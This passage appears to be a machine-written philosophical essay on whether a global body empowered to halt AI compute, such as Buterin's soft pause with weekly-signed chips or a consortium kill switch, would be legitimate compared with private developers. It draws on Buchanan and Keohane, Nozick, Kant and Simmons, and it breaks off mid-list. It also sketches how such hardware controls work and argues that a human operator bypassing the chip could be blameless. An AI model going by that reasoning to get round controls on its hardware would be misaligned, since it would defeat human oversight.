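# Should a global body with power to halt AI be judged against the private developers it would restrain?

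## The proposed halt body and what it means to call it legitimate

A halt body is a proposed global authority with the power to stop, or sharply cut, the computing power that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. No such body exists, and the developers, the few private companies that build the most capable AI models, currently choose their own pace. People who want a halt body fear that AI will become dangerous faster than the world can prepare for it. Computing power is an obvious place to intervene because the largest models need great quantities of expensive chips in a small number of data centres. Critics ask what would give a halt body the right to issue orders to the whole world. One reply is that the developers already expose everyone to the risks of AI, and nobody elected them either. On this view, it is fairer to compare a halt body with the developers than with an ideal world government.

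### The soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, described one form of halt, the soft pause, in a January 2025 post called *d/acc* (2025). The title abbreviates his programme of speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power. He proposed a capability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical period. A year of soft pause would allow about five weeks' worth of ordinary computing with a 90% cut, and less than four days' worth with a 99% cut. Buterin wants the time for preparation, and thinks a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

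The soft pause is his second choice. He would start with liability, letting people who suffer damage sue the users of a model, the firms that offer it as a service, the companies that built it, and perhaps even the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. He would turn to the hardware only if he became convinced that the danger called for something more "muscular". He calls both measures "temporary stopgaps", since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

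He mentions two approaches for the hardware. The simpler one is to register machines and verify where each one is, so that an authority ordering a shutdown would know what to shut down. In the more elaborate one, manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a trusted chip that lets the machine keep running only if it receives signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A signature here is a cryptographic code that only the signer can produce and any machine can check. Any one of the three bodies could therefore halt the hardware at the end of the week by refusing to sign.

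Because the same codes would unlock every machine or none, the signers could not keep one country's data centres running while shutting down another's. Buterin wants this because he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and he expects any ordinary safety law to exempt the armed forces of the government that passes it. Such exemptions would be much harder to make with chips that accept the same codes everywhere than with a legal order to shut down.

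Buterin proposes a soft pause if there were "warning signs" that near-superintelligent AI had begun to risk catastrophic damage, but he does not say who would judge those signs or name the three bodies. The chip would go into newly made hardware, so the switch would not take full effect until older machines fell out of use. Whichever organisations held the keys would together form a halt body, even if each had spent decades doing something else.

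Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* that Buterin repeated the idea in December 2025, when the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on large AI data centres. Buterin preferred building an emergency "pause button" to slowing AI straight away.

In October 2023, about fifteen months before Buterin's post, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed that the consortium enforce a global compute cap, which would bar anyone else from training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. It also gave the consortium an emergency "kill switch" that regulators could use to halt training or withdraw a model already in use.

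### What developers decide now

Without such a body, a developer chooses whether to train a more powerful model, whether and when to release it, and whether to stop. Freese (2026), in a short personal blog post, *The Pause Button Nobody Owns*, compares this to a car in which the person pressing the accelerator also decides when the car is going too fast. Freese writes that governments may advise and scientists may warn, but the decision stays with an organisation whose money and reputation depend on continuing.

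Some proposals for restraint still leave the decision with the developer. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for a developer stopping its capability research without waiting for its rivals, and resuming if they do not follow. Part of the appeal is that the company can define the pause to fit its own teams and ways of working, which disrupts less than a definition that many parties have to agree on. Irving would have the company invite other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time, but until they do, the company itself decides what counts as a pause.

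The writer Scott Alexander wants to keep open a more ambitious course, "Plan C", which Buterin attacks in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the advice that worried employees of AI companies should quit and speak out.) As Buterin summarises Plan C, the companies that care most about safety race ahead of the rest. On the brink of dangerous superintelligence, they agree to pause, use their lead to make one AI safe, and release it at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up. Companies make every choice in this plan. Buterin considers it functionally the same as the openly domineering plans of people who simply want their own side to win. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also worries such a race could narrow decisions about AI to executives, their policy advisers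 and government officials. The article also reports a different remedy, which is to split a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across several jurisdictions so that no single organisation can easily control the whole.

All these critics are troubled by risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm by one's own choice. A driver who speeds through a village imposes a risk on the villagers even when nobody gets hurt. AI developers have themselves acknowledged the danger of their work. Miotti and Wasil recall that the heads of the three leading companies signed a 2023 statement placing the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and that one of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. They also quote Ian Hogarth, then chair of the British government's AI taskforce, who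 wrote that it "felt deeply wrong" for a small group of private companies to make decisions without democratic oversight that might affect every life on Earth.

### Legitimacy, accountability and baselines

The fact that developers impose risks does not establish what a halt body may do about them. That depends on what makes such a body legitimate, and "legitimate" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in arguments about global institutions. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish them in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They were writing about organisations such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, but their definitions also apply to a halt body.

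Legitimacy in the moral sense is the right to rule. An institution has it when the people who run it are morally justified in making rules and trying to get others to comply, and the people under those rules have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they approve of each rule. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a club member who, having agreed to follow the rules, has a reason to follow even one they think is silly. Suppose the signers of a soft pause withhold their codes one week, and a data centre operator believes they have misread the evidence. The operator still has a moral reason not to tamper with the chips if the halt body is legitimate, but faces only the technical obstacle if the body is merely powerful.

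Buterin's scheme does not quite fit the definition. Buchanan and Keohane were writing about institutions that generally do not use coercive power. Philosophers usually discuss a kind of legitimacy for states that includes a justification for coercion, and Buchanan and Keohane set it aside as too strong for such institutions. But under Buterin's scheme, machines stop when the codes fail to arrive, whether or not their owners agree. A halt body with that power would probably need to justify force as well as rules, and in that respect it looks more like a state than like the World Trade Organization.

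Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can have the right to rule without being fully just. People disagree about justice, so they could never unite behind any institution if legitimacy required full justice. The fitting response to a legitimate institution's faults is to reform it, whereas an institution that lacks legitimacy has no basis for its claim to authority, and nobody owes it support.

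The second meaning is legitimacy belief, which is people's belief that an institution has the right to rule, whether or not it does. A king whose subjects all accept that God appointed him enjoys a great deal of legitimacy belief, but this does not show that he has any right to the throne. Opinion polls are, at most, evidence of this kind of legitimacy. Miotti and Wasil cite a 2023 YouGov poll, commissioned by Control AI, the campaign group they both worked for, in which 78% of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" to regulate powerful AI. Taken at face value, the poll shows that many people liked the idea of such a body. It is weaker evidence that they would think a particular body was entitled to give orders, and it does not show whether they would be right. Legitimacy belief still matters in practice. Buchanan and Keohane expect multilateral institutions to thrive only if democratic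 publics see them as legitimate.

The legitimacy bar is the set of conditions an institution must meet to earn that right. Some people would require the consent of states, and others would require democratic control by everyone the institution affects. Buchanan and Keohane reject both as complete standards. One of the conditions they propose instead is comparative benefit, which requires that an institution provide benefits not otherwise obtainable and that no feasible alternative clearly outperform it.

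Both sides of the argument invoke accountability, usually to say that the other side lacks it. In Buchanan and Keohane's analysis, accountability has three elements: standards that the accountable party must meet, information that lets others judge whether it has met them, and the power of those others to penalize it when it has not. A restaurant kitchen is accountable to a health inspector when there is a hygiene code and the inspector can look inside and fine the owner or close the restaurant. The inspector needs both powers, because without access she would have to guess whether the kitchen met the code, and without penalties she could not act on what she found.

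The definition also shows that accountability is always to somebody. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, but that this does little for the people its decisions affect. A claim that a developer or a halt body is accountable therefore needs to specify to whom and against which standards.

The last term is the baseline, the state of affairs with which one compares an institution. A halt body might look attractive compared with developers racing without restraint, but much less so compared with well-enforced national laws. Buchanan and Keohane sometimes refer to the "noninstitutional alternative", roughly what would happen with no institution in the field. Advocates of a halt body usually choose a baseline that is easier to picture, in which the developers carry on as they are.

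### The comparative argument

Freese's post holds the argument in miniature, since it moves from the conflict of interest inside the companies to the need for someone outside the race with legitimate power to stop it. Laid out as premises, a fuller version runs like this:

1. The most capable AI models may cause grave harm across the whole world.
2. By choosing to train and release such models, a few developers impose that risk on everyone.
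3. Most of the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it and have no say in the developers' choices.
4. Without a halt body, the developers will go on making those choices.
5. A halt body would reduce the risk and give people outside the companies more of a say, without doing greater harm of its own.
6. The right baseline for judging an institution is what would happen without it, not an ideal government.
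7. Therefore a halt body, judged against the right baseline, does better than the developers.

The sixth premise is what makes the argument distinctive. Without accepting it, a critic can grant every complaint about the developers and still object that a halt body would fall far short of what people rightly demand of a government. A critic who does accept it needs a different objection, such as disputing that the body would do less harm than it prevents, or that developers would choose unchecked without it.

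Even if the argument works, people may want to draw conclusions of very different strength from it. The weakest is that a halt body would be better than leaving matters to the developers. This only ranks two arrangements, and the premises are enough to support it if they are true. Similarly, a neighbour might manage a family's money better than the family does without having any right to do so.

A stronger conclusion is that a halt body need only meet a lower standard of legitimacy than people would normally set for an institution with such power. Ranking the halt body above the developers supports this only if we also accept that the worse the alternative, the fewer or weaker the conditions an institution has to satisfy. Ordinary morality sometimes works this way. For example, a passer-by with a little first-aid training may set a broken leg far from any hospital, though no hospital would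 let them do it. But someone could accept that a halt body is better than the developers and still hold that the conditions for ruling stay fixed however bad things get. Anyone who thinks the standard drops has to say how far, which conditions remain, and whether it rises again when the emergency ends. The last question matters for a soft pause, which Buterin intends to last a year or two, because the signing bodies might last much longer.

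The strongest conclusion is that the halt body has the right to rule. To support it, someone must show that a particular body, with particular members and procedures, meets even the lowered standard, and must give the people under that body a reason to defer to it rather than to a rival. Buchanan and Keohane point out that everyone may agree that any of several institutions would be better than none and still disagree about which one deserves support. A UN agency, a new treaty organisation of the leading AI powers and a self-appointed committee of scientists might each do better than the developers acting alone. If they gave conflicting orders, a data centre operator would have to know which to obey, and knowing that all three are better than the developers alone would not settle that.

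## The case for comparing the body with what would happen without it

Buchanan and Keohane give comparison a large part in deciding who has the right to rule, though they warn that being better than nothing does not establish which institution people should obey. Advocates of a body with power to halt AI can also draw on two other accounts. One starts from the right to defend people against danger, and the other from Immanuel Kant's view that no private person may set terms for everyone else. Someone who accepts the premises of one of these three accounts may have to reject another.

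### A grim alternative and a lower bar

The traditional test of a global institution is whether states consented to it. Buchanan and Keohane reject this test because many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights. Such a government has no legitimacy to confer by signing a treaty. They also reject requiring every state's consent as a way to protect weak countries from strong ones. They argue that this would give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states usually have less to fear from powerful states acting inside an institution than outside it.

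They take the consent of democracies more seriously, and presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. But they do not think it is enough. A small democracy may have little real choice about joining the World Trade Organization, because staying out would cost it so much. Once an institution is running, its officials make many decisions that are only distantly connected to any vote. And many of the people it affects live in countries that are not democracies, so the consent of democratic governments does not make it accountable to them. They also do not think every democracy has to agree. If states set up an institution to restrain unjust wars, a democracy waging one could not make the institution illegitimate by objecting.

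Global democracy would avoid some of these problems by giving everyone an equal say, but Buchanan and Keohane see no prospect of it. The world has no political structure through which its people could control such institutions, and no worldwide public that regularly discusses common problems. A federation of existing states would include many illegitimate ones. If a critic demands a world election before anyone stops a data centre, an advocate of a halt body can therefore reply that nobody is able to hold one.

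Comparative benefit can supply some of the justification for a global institution that consent cannot. On this account, the benefits an institution provides are people's main reason to treat its rules as binding, so its claim to rule is weaker if it cannot do the job that was supposed to justify it. A rival also counts against it, but only if the rival would provide significantly greater benefits, respect basic human rights, and be possible to set up without excessive burden. A workable treaty that did much more good would therefore be an objection to a body with power to halt AI, but an imaginary perfect regulator would not.

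In *Governance and Legitimacy*, a lecture on places where government is weak, Keohane (2007) reduced the condition to the question "as compared to what?" The alternative he had in mind was Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all, the violent disorder that the seventeenth-century philosopher expected where nobody governs. Keohane thought that where this is the alternative, governance will not be good, and one should ask whether it is acceptable. Advocates of a halt body reason the same way, with an AI catastrophe in place of Hobbes's war.

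Comparative benefit is one of three substantive conditions in the joint paper. Another is minimal moral acceptability, which requires an institution not to persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence. The third is institutional integrity, which an institution lacks when its conduct departs grossly from its own procedures or professed goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which in the 1990s let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion worth, and more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

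Normally an institution should meet all three conditions. But the two writers allow that, in extraordinary circumstances, people might reasonably regard an institution as legitimate even though it failed one or two of them. They describe a case in which:

- there is no feasible and accessible alternative institutional arrangement;
- what would happen without an institution is sufficiently grim;
- there is reason to believe that the institution has the resources and the political will to correct the fault.

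This is the best support in their paper for the comparative argument, because here a bad alternative affects whether an institution has the right to rule as well as how it ranks. Applied to AI, the reasoning would go like this:

1. Neither the consent of every state nor global democracy is the right test for a global institution.
2. People have reason to accept such an institution mainly because it provides benefits they cannot otherwise get.
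3. If no other arrangement would provide those benefits and the outlook without them is grim, an institution can have the right to rule despite a serious fault that it is able and willing to correct.
4. Without a halt body the outlook for AI is grim, and no other feasible arrangement would prevent the harm.
5. A particular halt body is able and willing to correct its faults.
6. Therefore that body can have the right to rule despite them.

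The fourth premise depends largely on which alternative one has in mind. The fifth is harder to support, because a body that does not exist has no record. A founding treaty could provide money, inspectors and a procedure for amendments, but political will shows only in what officials do after they make a mistake. The signers in Buterin's scheme might be organisations with long records, but decades of competent work on, say, public health would be weak evidence of how their staff would behave after mistakenly shutting down most of the world's AI hardware. They would also have little time to correct a fault, because one that took five years to fix would outlast the soft pause.

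The concession covers only one or two of Buchanan and Keohane's three substantive conditions, and they have other requirements. Democratic states must continue to consent, and the institution must give outsiders the information they need to judge it and to dispute its goals. If it persistently withholds that information, Buchanan and Keohane presume it is illegitimate. A halt body that kept its evidence about AI secret would therefore have trouble using the danger as an excuse, since outsiders could not check how bad the alternative was.

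They also weigh an institution's faults against its benefits. For example, they would forgive a lack of integrity in an institution that protects basic human rights when the alternatives are even worse, but they would not forgive an institution for abusing human rights because it was good at liberalising trade. Keohane is stricter in his lecture. He calls a regime illegitimate if it fails either minimal moral acceptability or comparative benefit, so only a lack of integrity can be excused. His version seems safer to apply to a halt body. A body that did no better than the alternatives could hardly be excused because the alternatives were bad, and one that persistently cut people off from food or medicine by stopping the machines that deliver them would be doing the kind of harm it was created to prevent.

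### Stopping a danger without ruling anyone

Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in it at a stranger and is about to spin the cylinder and pull the trigger. A passer-by would be justified in knocking the gun out of his hand, even though nobody elected her, and she would not be claiming a right to tell him how to live afterwards. If a body with power to halt AI would only be doing the same on a larger scale, much of the argument about world government is irrelevant.

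The idea has a long history. The English philosopher John Locke held that in a state of nature, where people live without a government, each person may enforce the natural rights that everyone has. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, took up the same starting point and asked what people in that condition may do about risk. As a case for a halt body, the argument runs:

1. Anyone may stop a person who is wrongfully exposing others to serious danger, using no more force than necessary.
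2. People acting together may do what each of them may do alone.
3. Developers are wrongfully exposing others to serious danger.
4. A halt body would only stop them.
5. Therefore a halt body needs no authority that ordinary people lack.

One possible objection to the first premise is that dangerous activities should be allowed as long as whoever carries them out pays for the damage. Nozick replies that some injuries are beyond compensation, so a rule of "harm and pay" could not cover them, and that others cause fear even when payment is certain. He imagines being told, "I may break your arm in the next month," and being promised $2,000 if it happens. Even someone who had envied a neighbour for collecting the same sum after a fall would spend the month jumping at noises. If a society allowed such bargains, many people whose arms were never broken would also be afraid, and nobody would compensate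 them for their fear.

Both replies apply to the worst outcomes feared from AI. If everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Short of that, a developer that caused damage across the world might owe far more than it owned. Nozick also asks how people can be free to impose risks on others whom they could not afford to compensate.

Nozick states the right to intervene most directly when writing about a person who punishes supposed wrongdoers by a very unreliable method, such as reading tea leaves. "Anyone, acting in self-defense, may stop him," he writes. He thinks others may stop this person even if he acts only once in ten years, too rarely to cause general alarm.

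Nozick also sketches how much force a defender may use. Let H be the harm that the attacker threatens, and let r be the attacker's responsibility for it, from 0 for someone wholly blameless to 1 for someone fully responsible. The most harm a defender may inflict is f(H) + r × H, where f(H) rises with H and is never less than H. A defender may therefore do more harm to a culpable attacker than to a blameless one. Nobody may use more force than it takes to repel the attack, and if that would exceed the formula's limit, the defender must retreat. For a threat as large as a global catastrophe, the limit is so high that almost the only restraint is the rule against unnecessary force. The formula covers only force against the attacker, so it does not permit harming bystanders.

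The third premise raises a problem that Nozick admits he cannot solve. Nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk, so there has to be a line between acceptable risks and wrongful ones. He considers saying that an act violates someone's rights when the probability of a harm multiplied by its size reaches a fixed value, but he finds no principled way to choose that value. One candidate is the size of the smallest harm that would violate someone's rights if it were certain to happen. However, the natural-rights tradition counts even the theft of a pin as a violation, so there is no smallest harm to use. Mines and railways may be as dangerous to a passer-by as Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, but societies permit them because they consider them valuable enough. Nozick says that no central body in a state of nature is able or entitled to make that decision.

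This leaves would-be defenders to judge for themselves whether AI has crossed the line. That is easier if the risk is very high. Someone who accepts an estimate as high as Amodei's can think developers are over the line without knowing exactly where it lies, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million will see the halt body as the aggressor. Whether the risk is wrongful also depends on whether people have agreed to it.

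The fourth premise is doubtful even if one accepts the high estimate. A soft pause would switch off industrial AI hardware, much of which might be analysing medical scans or forecasting storms. The passer-by in the square is entitled to disarm the gunman, but not to lock up everyone else there for a year in case one of them is armed. A cap on the largest training runs would be closer to disarming the gunman, since it would leave most other users alone. But it would still be a standing rule about which projects are too dangerous, so whoever wrote and revised it would be governing.

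Nozick's principle of compensation is a partial answer for people whom a prohibition hurts. If we forbid someone to do something that only might harm others, and the ban puts that person at a disadvantage, we must make up for the disadvantage. His example is a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. This person might have driven for a lifetime without an accident, and the ban is a serious burden in a society that depends on cars, so the people it makes safer should pay for taxis or a driver. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who must give up a dangerous but very profitable process and has other good ways of making a living.

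Nozick holds that people may have a right to forbid an activity only on condition that they pay. This is his answer to critics who may think the principle confused, since people either have a right to forbid the activity and need not pay, or have no such right and should leave it alone. Developers would probably get little from this principle, because a company that can still sell safer products is in much the same position as the manufacturer. Hospitals and weather services would have a better claim, because their work does not endanger anyone. Stopping it looks more like taking something that belongs to them than banning a risky activity, and Nozick's ordinary rule is then to restore people to the position they would otherwise have been in.

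A global body that compensated the developers it halted would need a very large fund. Having to pay would also be a check on its power. Nozick expects that if a ban's safety benefits are worth less than what it takes from the people it restrains, its supporters will be unable or unwilling to pay enough compensation, and he thinks this is right.

Nozick hoped to justify a whole minimal state in this way. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), the crucial step is that a protection agency that dominates an area may forbid outsiders to enforce their own rights, because private enforcement threatens open conflict or at least the fear of it, but must compensate them. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step. An advocate who only wants to stop a particular dangerous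 project needs much less than Nozick did, but one who wants a single body to decide for the whole world when AI may run needs something like his disputed step from defence to monopoly. Even if that step succeeded, it would not settle whether the body had a right to rule particular people, which some, like the philosopher A. John Simmons, separate from whether an institution is justified.

### A public judge instead of private judgment

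Campaigners convinced that a data centre threatens everyone's life might force their way in to cut the power, and guards equally convinced that the machines are harmless might resist. Each side would sincerely believe it was defending people against an attack. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein, 2009), a study of Kant's political philosophy, argues that in a state of nature there is no answer to who the aggressor is, because nobody has a duty to defer to anyone else's judgment. A court can give an answer that binds both sides.

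Locke would attribute much of the trouble in such cases to human failings, such as bias in one's own favour. On Ripstein's reading, Kant thinks the trouble would remain even among perfectly well-meaning people. Each person has a right to be independent of other people's choices. When one private person decides what another must do, or how far another's rights extend, the second is subject to the first, however wise the decision. Only an omnilateral will, which acts in the name of all through public law, can make rules for everyone without this kind of subjection. *Authority and Coercion*, a separate article by Ripstein, argues that official force is justified because arbitrary individual force prevails without it, even when people act in good faith. This argument also compares the institution with life without it, but on the basis of who decides rather than how much harm follows.

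The part that applies best to AI is about carelessness. Ordinary law requires people to take the care that a reasonable person would take, and does not excuse them because they tried their best. Ripstein's Kantian reason for this is that if doing my best were enough, the safety you were entitled to would depend on my abilities and judgment. A developer puts the public in this position when it writes its own safety policy, decides how much risk is tolerable and certifies that its new model is within the limit. The objection is that its staff, however cautious and sincere, are setting the limits of other people's rights.

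The Kantian case for a halt body can be set out as follows:

1. Everyone has a right to be independent of other private people's choices.
2. If a private party decides for everyone how much danger it may expose them to, it violates that independence.
3. Developers now decide this for the whole world.
4. Only a public authority can set and apply such a limit on behalf of everyone.
5. People who cannot avoid affecting one another have a duty to create a public authority, and may compel one another to join.
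6. Therefore people may compel developers to accept a public authority over AI.

A developer could object to the third premise by saying that developers give nobody orders. Simmons points out that people constantly limit one another's options without asking, for example by buying a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein agrees that this is harmless. Other collectors already had a duty to leave someone else's stamp alone, and the sale changes their prospects without giving them a new duty. A company that makes other people's skills obsolete looks much like the stamp buyer, so the Kantian argument does not justify halting AI over lost jobs alone. The argument is more plausible for physical danger, because the developer is then deciding how much care it owes to other people's bodies.

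Ripstein grants, however, that a person's right over their own body does not lead directly to a duty to form a state. Kant derives that duty from property and contracts, which he thinks nobody can conclusively hold without public institutions. He gives the state the power to set standards for bodily safety only after establishing it on that basis. If an advocate of a halt body applies the same argument across borders, it seems to justify a world state in charge of property, contracts and much else. If the advocate leaves property out, the argument no longer supports a duty to create a new authority.

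Kant did not argue for a world state on these grounds. Ripstein notes that, for nations, parallel considerations lead Kant only to the conclusion that they must bring their disputes before a court. This makes the fifth premise the weakest when applied globally. Developers already live under governments that could legislate for them, and a Kantian might ask for strict national laws and an international court to hear one country's complaint about another's AI companies, rather than a body that can switch off the world's hardware.

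The argument also applies to the halt body. For Ripstein's Kant, a public authority has to separate making law, enforcing it and judging particular cases, because officials who can change the rule to suit the case in front of them are exercising force rather than law. Buterin's signers would therefore need a law defining what counts as a warning sign, and a separate judge to decide whether one had appeared. If they chose the criteria, interpreted them and withheld the codes, they would be three more private wills deciding for everyone, much as the developers do now.

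For the same reason, a Kantian cannot simply adopt Buchanan and Keohane's argument from benefits. Ripstein argues that an arrangement does not bind people just because it benefits them, since nobody may force others to take part in a scheme for their own good. If a halt body would save lives, a Kantian has a reason to want one with proper public authority, but that benefit does not give the body such authority.

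### How people use the argument about AI

*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* advises people with influence in governments not to negotiate a plan with the companies. It appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. If a plan fails because Sam Altman of OpenAI or the head of Google refuses, they write, "it is no plan at all." They call for a globally coordinated halt to the race towards superintelligence, and for some step that takes away the companies' power to decide.

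One of their reasons is that an individual executive can do little. They expect that if Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and its partner Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If OpenAI did close, a rival such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek, or another country, would continue the work. They want governments to consult experts on chips, data centres and monitoring foreign compliance. People whose expertise is in making AI more capable should have no veto over efforts to shut down their own work.

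Much of this argument is about what would work, and that part is persuasive if one shares the MIRI authors' view of the danger. A restraint that applies only to companies that accept it will miss the ones that most need restraining. They also have a good case that the body doesn't need the companies' consent to have the right to restrain them, for much the same reason that Buchanan and Keohane would not let a state waging an unjust war veto an institution meant to stop it. That reason holds only if what the companies are doing is wrong, which is the disputed premise in the argument from defence. Denying the companies a veto also leaves open whose agreement a halt body does need.

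Yudkowsky and Soares also say that, in their experience, most leaders of the top companies do not seem honest enough to make deals with. They partly exempt Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom they call, with low confidence, the "least bad option" for a policymaker who has to consult one of these leaders. A Kantian objection would not depend on the leaders' character, because a company led by perfectly honest people would still be deciding for everyone.

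One of those leaders, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has come close to agreeing that he should not have so much power. Rogelberg (2026), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, describes his November 2025 interview with the journalist Anderson Cooper on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. Amodei said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" and Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one."

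Not everyone thinks such remarks go against the speaker's interests. Rogelberg quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who responded to one of Anthropic's warnings that month by accusing people of spreading fear so that governments would regulate freely available AI models out of existence. If LeCun is right, Amodei's company might gain from the rules Amodei asks for. But Amodei's answer to Cooper is true whatever his motives, and it supports one premise of the comparative argument, that most people who bear the risk have no say in the developers' choices.

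An unelected company is not necessarily a problem. Nobody elects the head of a carmaker, but elected legislatures set the safety standards that cars must meet. The United States had no equivalent for AI when Amodei spoke. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves.

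Amodei's proposed remedy was "responsible and thoughtful regulation", not a halt. Anyone who uses his concession to argue for a global body with power to halt AI must also argue that national rules would fail, perhaps because a developer in a country with laxer laws would take over the work. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this. It would then be just as fair to ask Cooper's question of the people running the global body.

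## The case that a right to rule cannot be won by comparison

If the people running a halt body did face Cooper's question, they might answer that nobody elected the developers either, and that the developers would have done far more harm. Even if both claims were true, a data centre operator in Osaka could still ask what gave these people a right to switch off her machines. Some philosophers think no comparison with the developers can answer her, because she is asking about the body's relationship to her, not about how good the body is.

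### The firm and the unwilling customer

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes between a state's justification and its legitimacy. For him, to justify a kind of state is to show that it is morally acceptable and that people have reason to prefer it to every feasible way of living without a state. A particular state is legitimate, in his sense, if it has an exclusive right to impose duties on people, to have them comply, and to force them if they refuse.

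A state's justification depends on its general qualities, such as how just it is and how well it protects people. Its legitimacy depends on its dealings with each person, and the clearest case is a person who freely agreed to its rule. A state could therefore have a right to rule one resident but not her neighbour.

Simmons compares the state to a business. Suppose a firm starts collecting rubbish in a town where the council has stopped. Its prices are fair, and the town is plainly better off. Households that signed up owe the firm its fee, but a woman who takes her own rubbish to the tip owes it nothing, and the firm may not bill her or forbid her to go. Simmons grants that states do many things that firms cannot, but he thinks neither can acquire a right to the participation of unwilling people just by being useful to willing ones.

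A general duty to support good institutions would not give the better body a right to rule. If I have a duty to promote justice, I have a reason to support every just state, including a needier one abroad, but no special reason to obey the one I live in. Likewise, an operator who received conflicting orders from several bodies, each better than the developers, would have a reason to support them all but no duty to obey any of them.

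The comparative argument may not even establish justification. In a note on Hobbes, Simmons remarks that to justify an institution we must show that it is preferable to all the feasible alternatives, not just to the current situation or the worst one we can imagine. An advocate who shows only that a halt body would do better than the developers do now has not justified it, and would still need a separate argument for its legitimacy.

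Advocates can reply with the argument from defence, since the developers, unlike the woman with the compost heap, are not harmless. Simmons agrees that anyone may do some things, especially in a crisis. He thinks that even the government of the Third Reich, which was illegitimate and should not have existed, was justified in punishing rapists, because anyone may restrain a rapist. A halt body with no right to rule could likewise be justified in stopping one reckless training run. But that would not make it the only body entitled to act, and nobody would be obliged to obey its next order. An operator who bypassed the chip to go on forecasting storms would have done nothing wrong, unless the forecasting itself endangered people.

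Simmons allows another exception. People may have to accept an institution's authority if that is the only way they can fulfil another moral duty. Advocates might say this describes the developers, since a company that stops alone may hand the work to a rival. Yet a company can act alone to fulfil its duty not to endanger people, by not training the model. Simmons thinks others have a right only to our fair share of effort towards everyone's security, not to whatever we could do to promote it best. So advocates need to claim that developers must help prevent a catastrophe as well as refrain from causing one. That is plausible for the companies that have done most to create the danger, but much less so for a hospital that runs the same chips.

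One large developer that stays outside a pause could defeat it. Simmons says that if an institution cannot survive when unwilling people merely decline to take part, it has no right to force them in. A developer that stays out to train a dangerous model is doing more than declining to take part, so this rule does not protect it. But the rule does protect a company whose models threaten nobody, even if switching off its machines would make the pause easier to police.

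A halt body could also seek the agreement Simmons requires. Manufacturers might write the weekly codes into the contract of sale, so that everyone who bought a chip accepted the body's power over it. The body would then have dealt directly with each buyer. But consent binds people only if it is free and informed. If every industrial AI chip came with the same condition, a company that refused it would have no chips. The patients and customers who depend on the machines would not be parties to the contract.

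Perhaps the best reply to Simmons is that his standard rules out nearly every government, since he believes that no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects. If he is right, the national governments that many critics would prefer to a halt body also have no right to rule most of their citizens, and we may only be able to rank the options. Simmons answers that legitimacy would still matter, because a legitimate institution may act more restrictively and the people under it can justify less resistance. States also become more legitimate as they come closer to being voluntary. By that measure, a halt body would claim an unusually restrictive power with very little consent. Readers who think governments can earn authority in other ways, such as through fair elections, will want a standard that at least some institutions can meet.

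### A bar that rises with power

Scherz offers such a standard for international institutions in *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*. She thinks most of them can't reasonably be expected to be fully democratic, but that a minimal standard like Buchanan and Keohane's is too weak for the powerful ones. She argues instead that the more political power an institution has, the more it must do to be legitimate. She defines political power as the authority to set binding rules, apply them and sometimes enforce them.

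Scherz's reason is that such power threatens people's autonomy in two ways. Rules may limit what people can do with their own lives, and people who have no part in making the rules lose their equal standing as joint authors of them. Her approach is very different from the passage in which Buchanan and Keohane excuse an institution's faults because the alternative is grim. For Scherz, the standard an institution must meet depends on how much power it has over people, and an effective halt body would have a great deal.

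She measures power along four dimensions:

- **Scope** is the range of issues on which the institution can set rules.
- **Domain sensitivity** is how much those issues matter to people's lives. A rule about which side of the road to drive on is much less sensitive than a rule about marriage.
- **Applicability** is whether the rules bind people directly or only after states have ratified and implemented them.
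- **Impact** is what the rules actually do, including side effects and effects on outsiders. It is a check in case the other three dimensions make an institution look weaker than it is.

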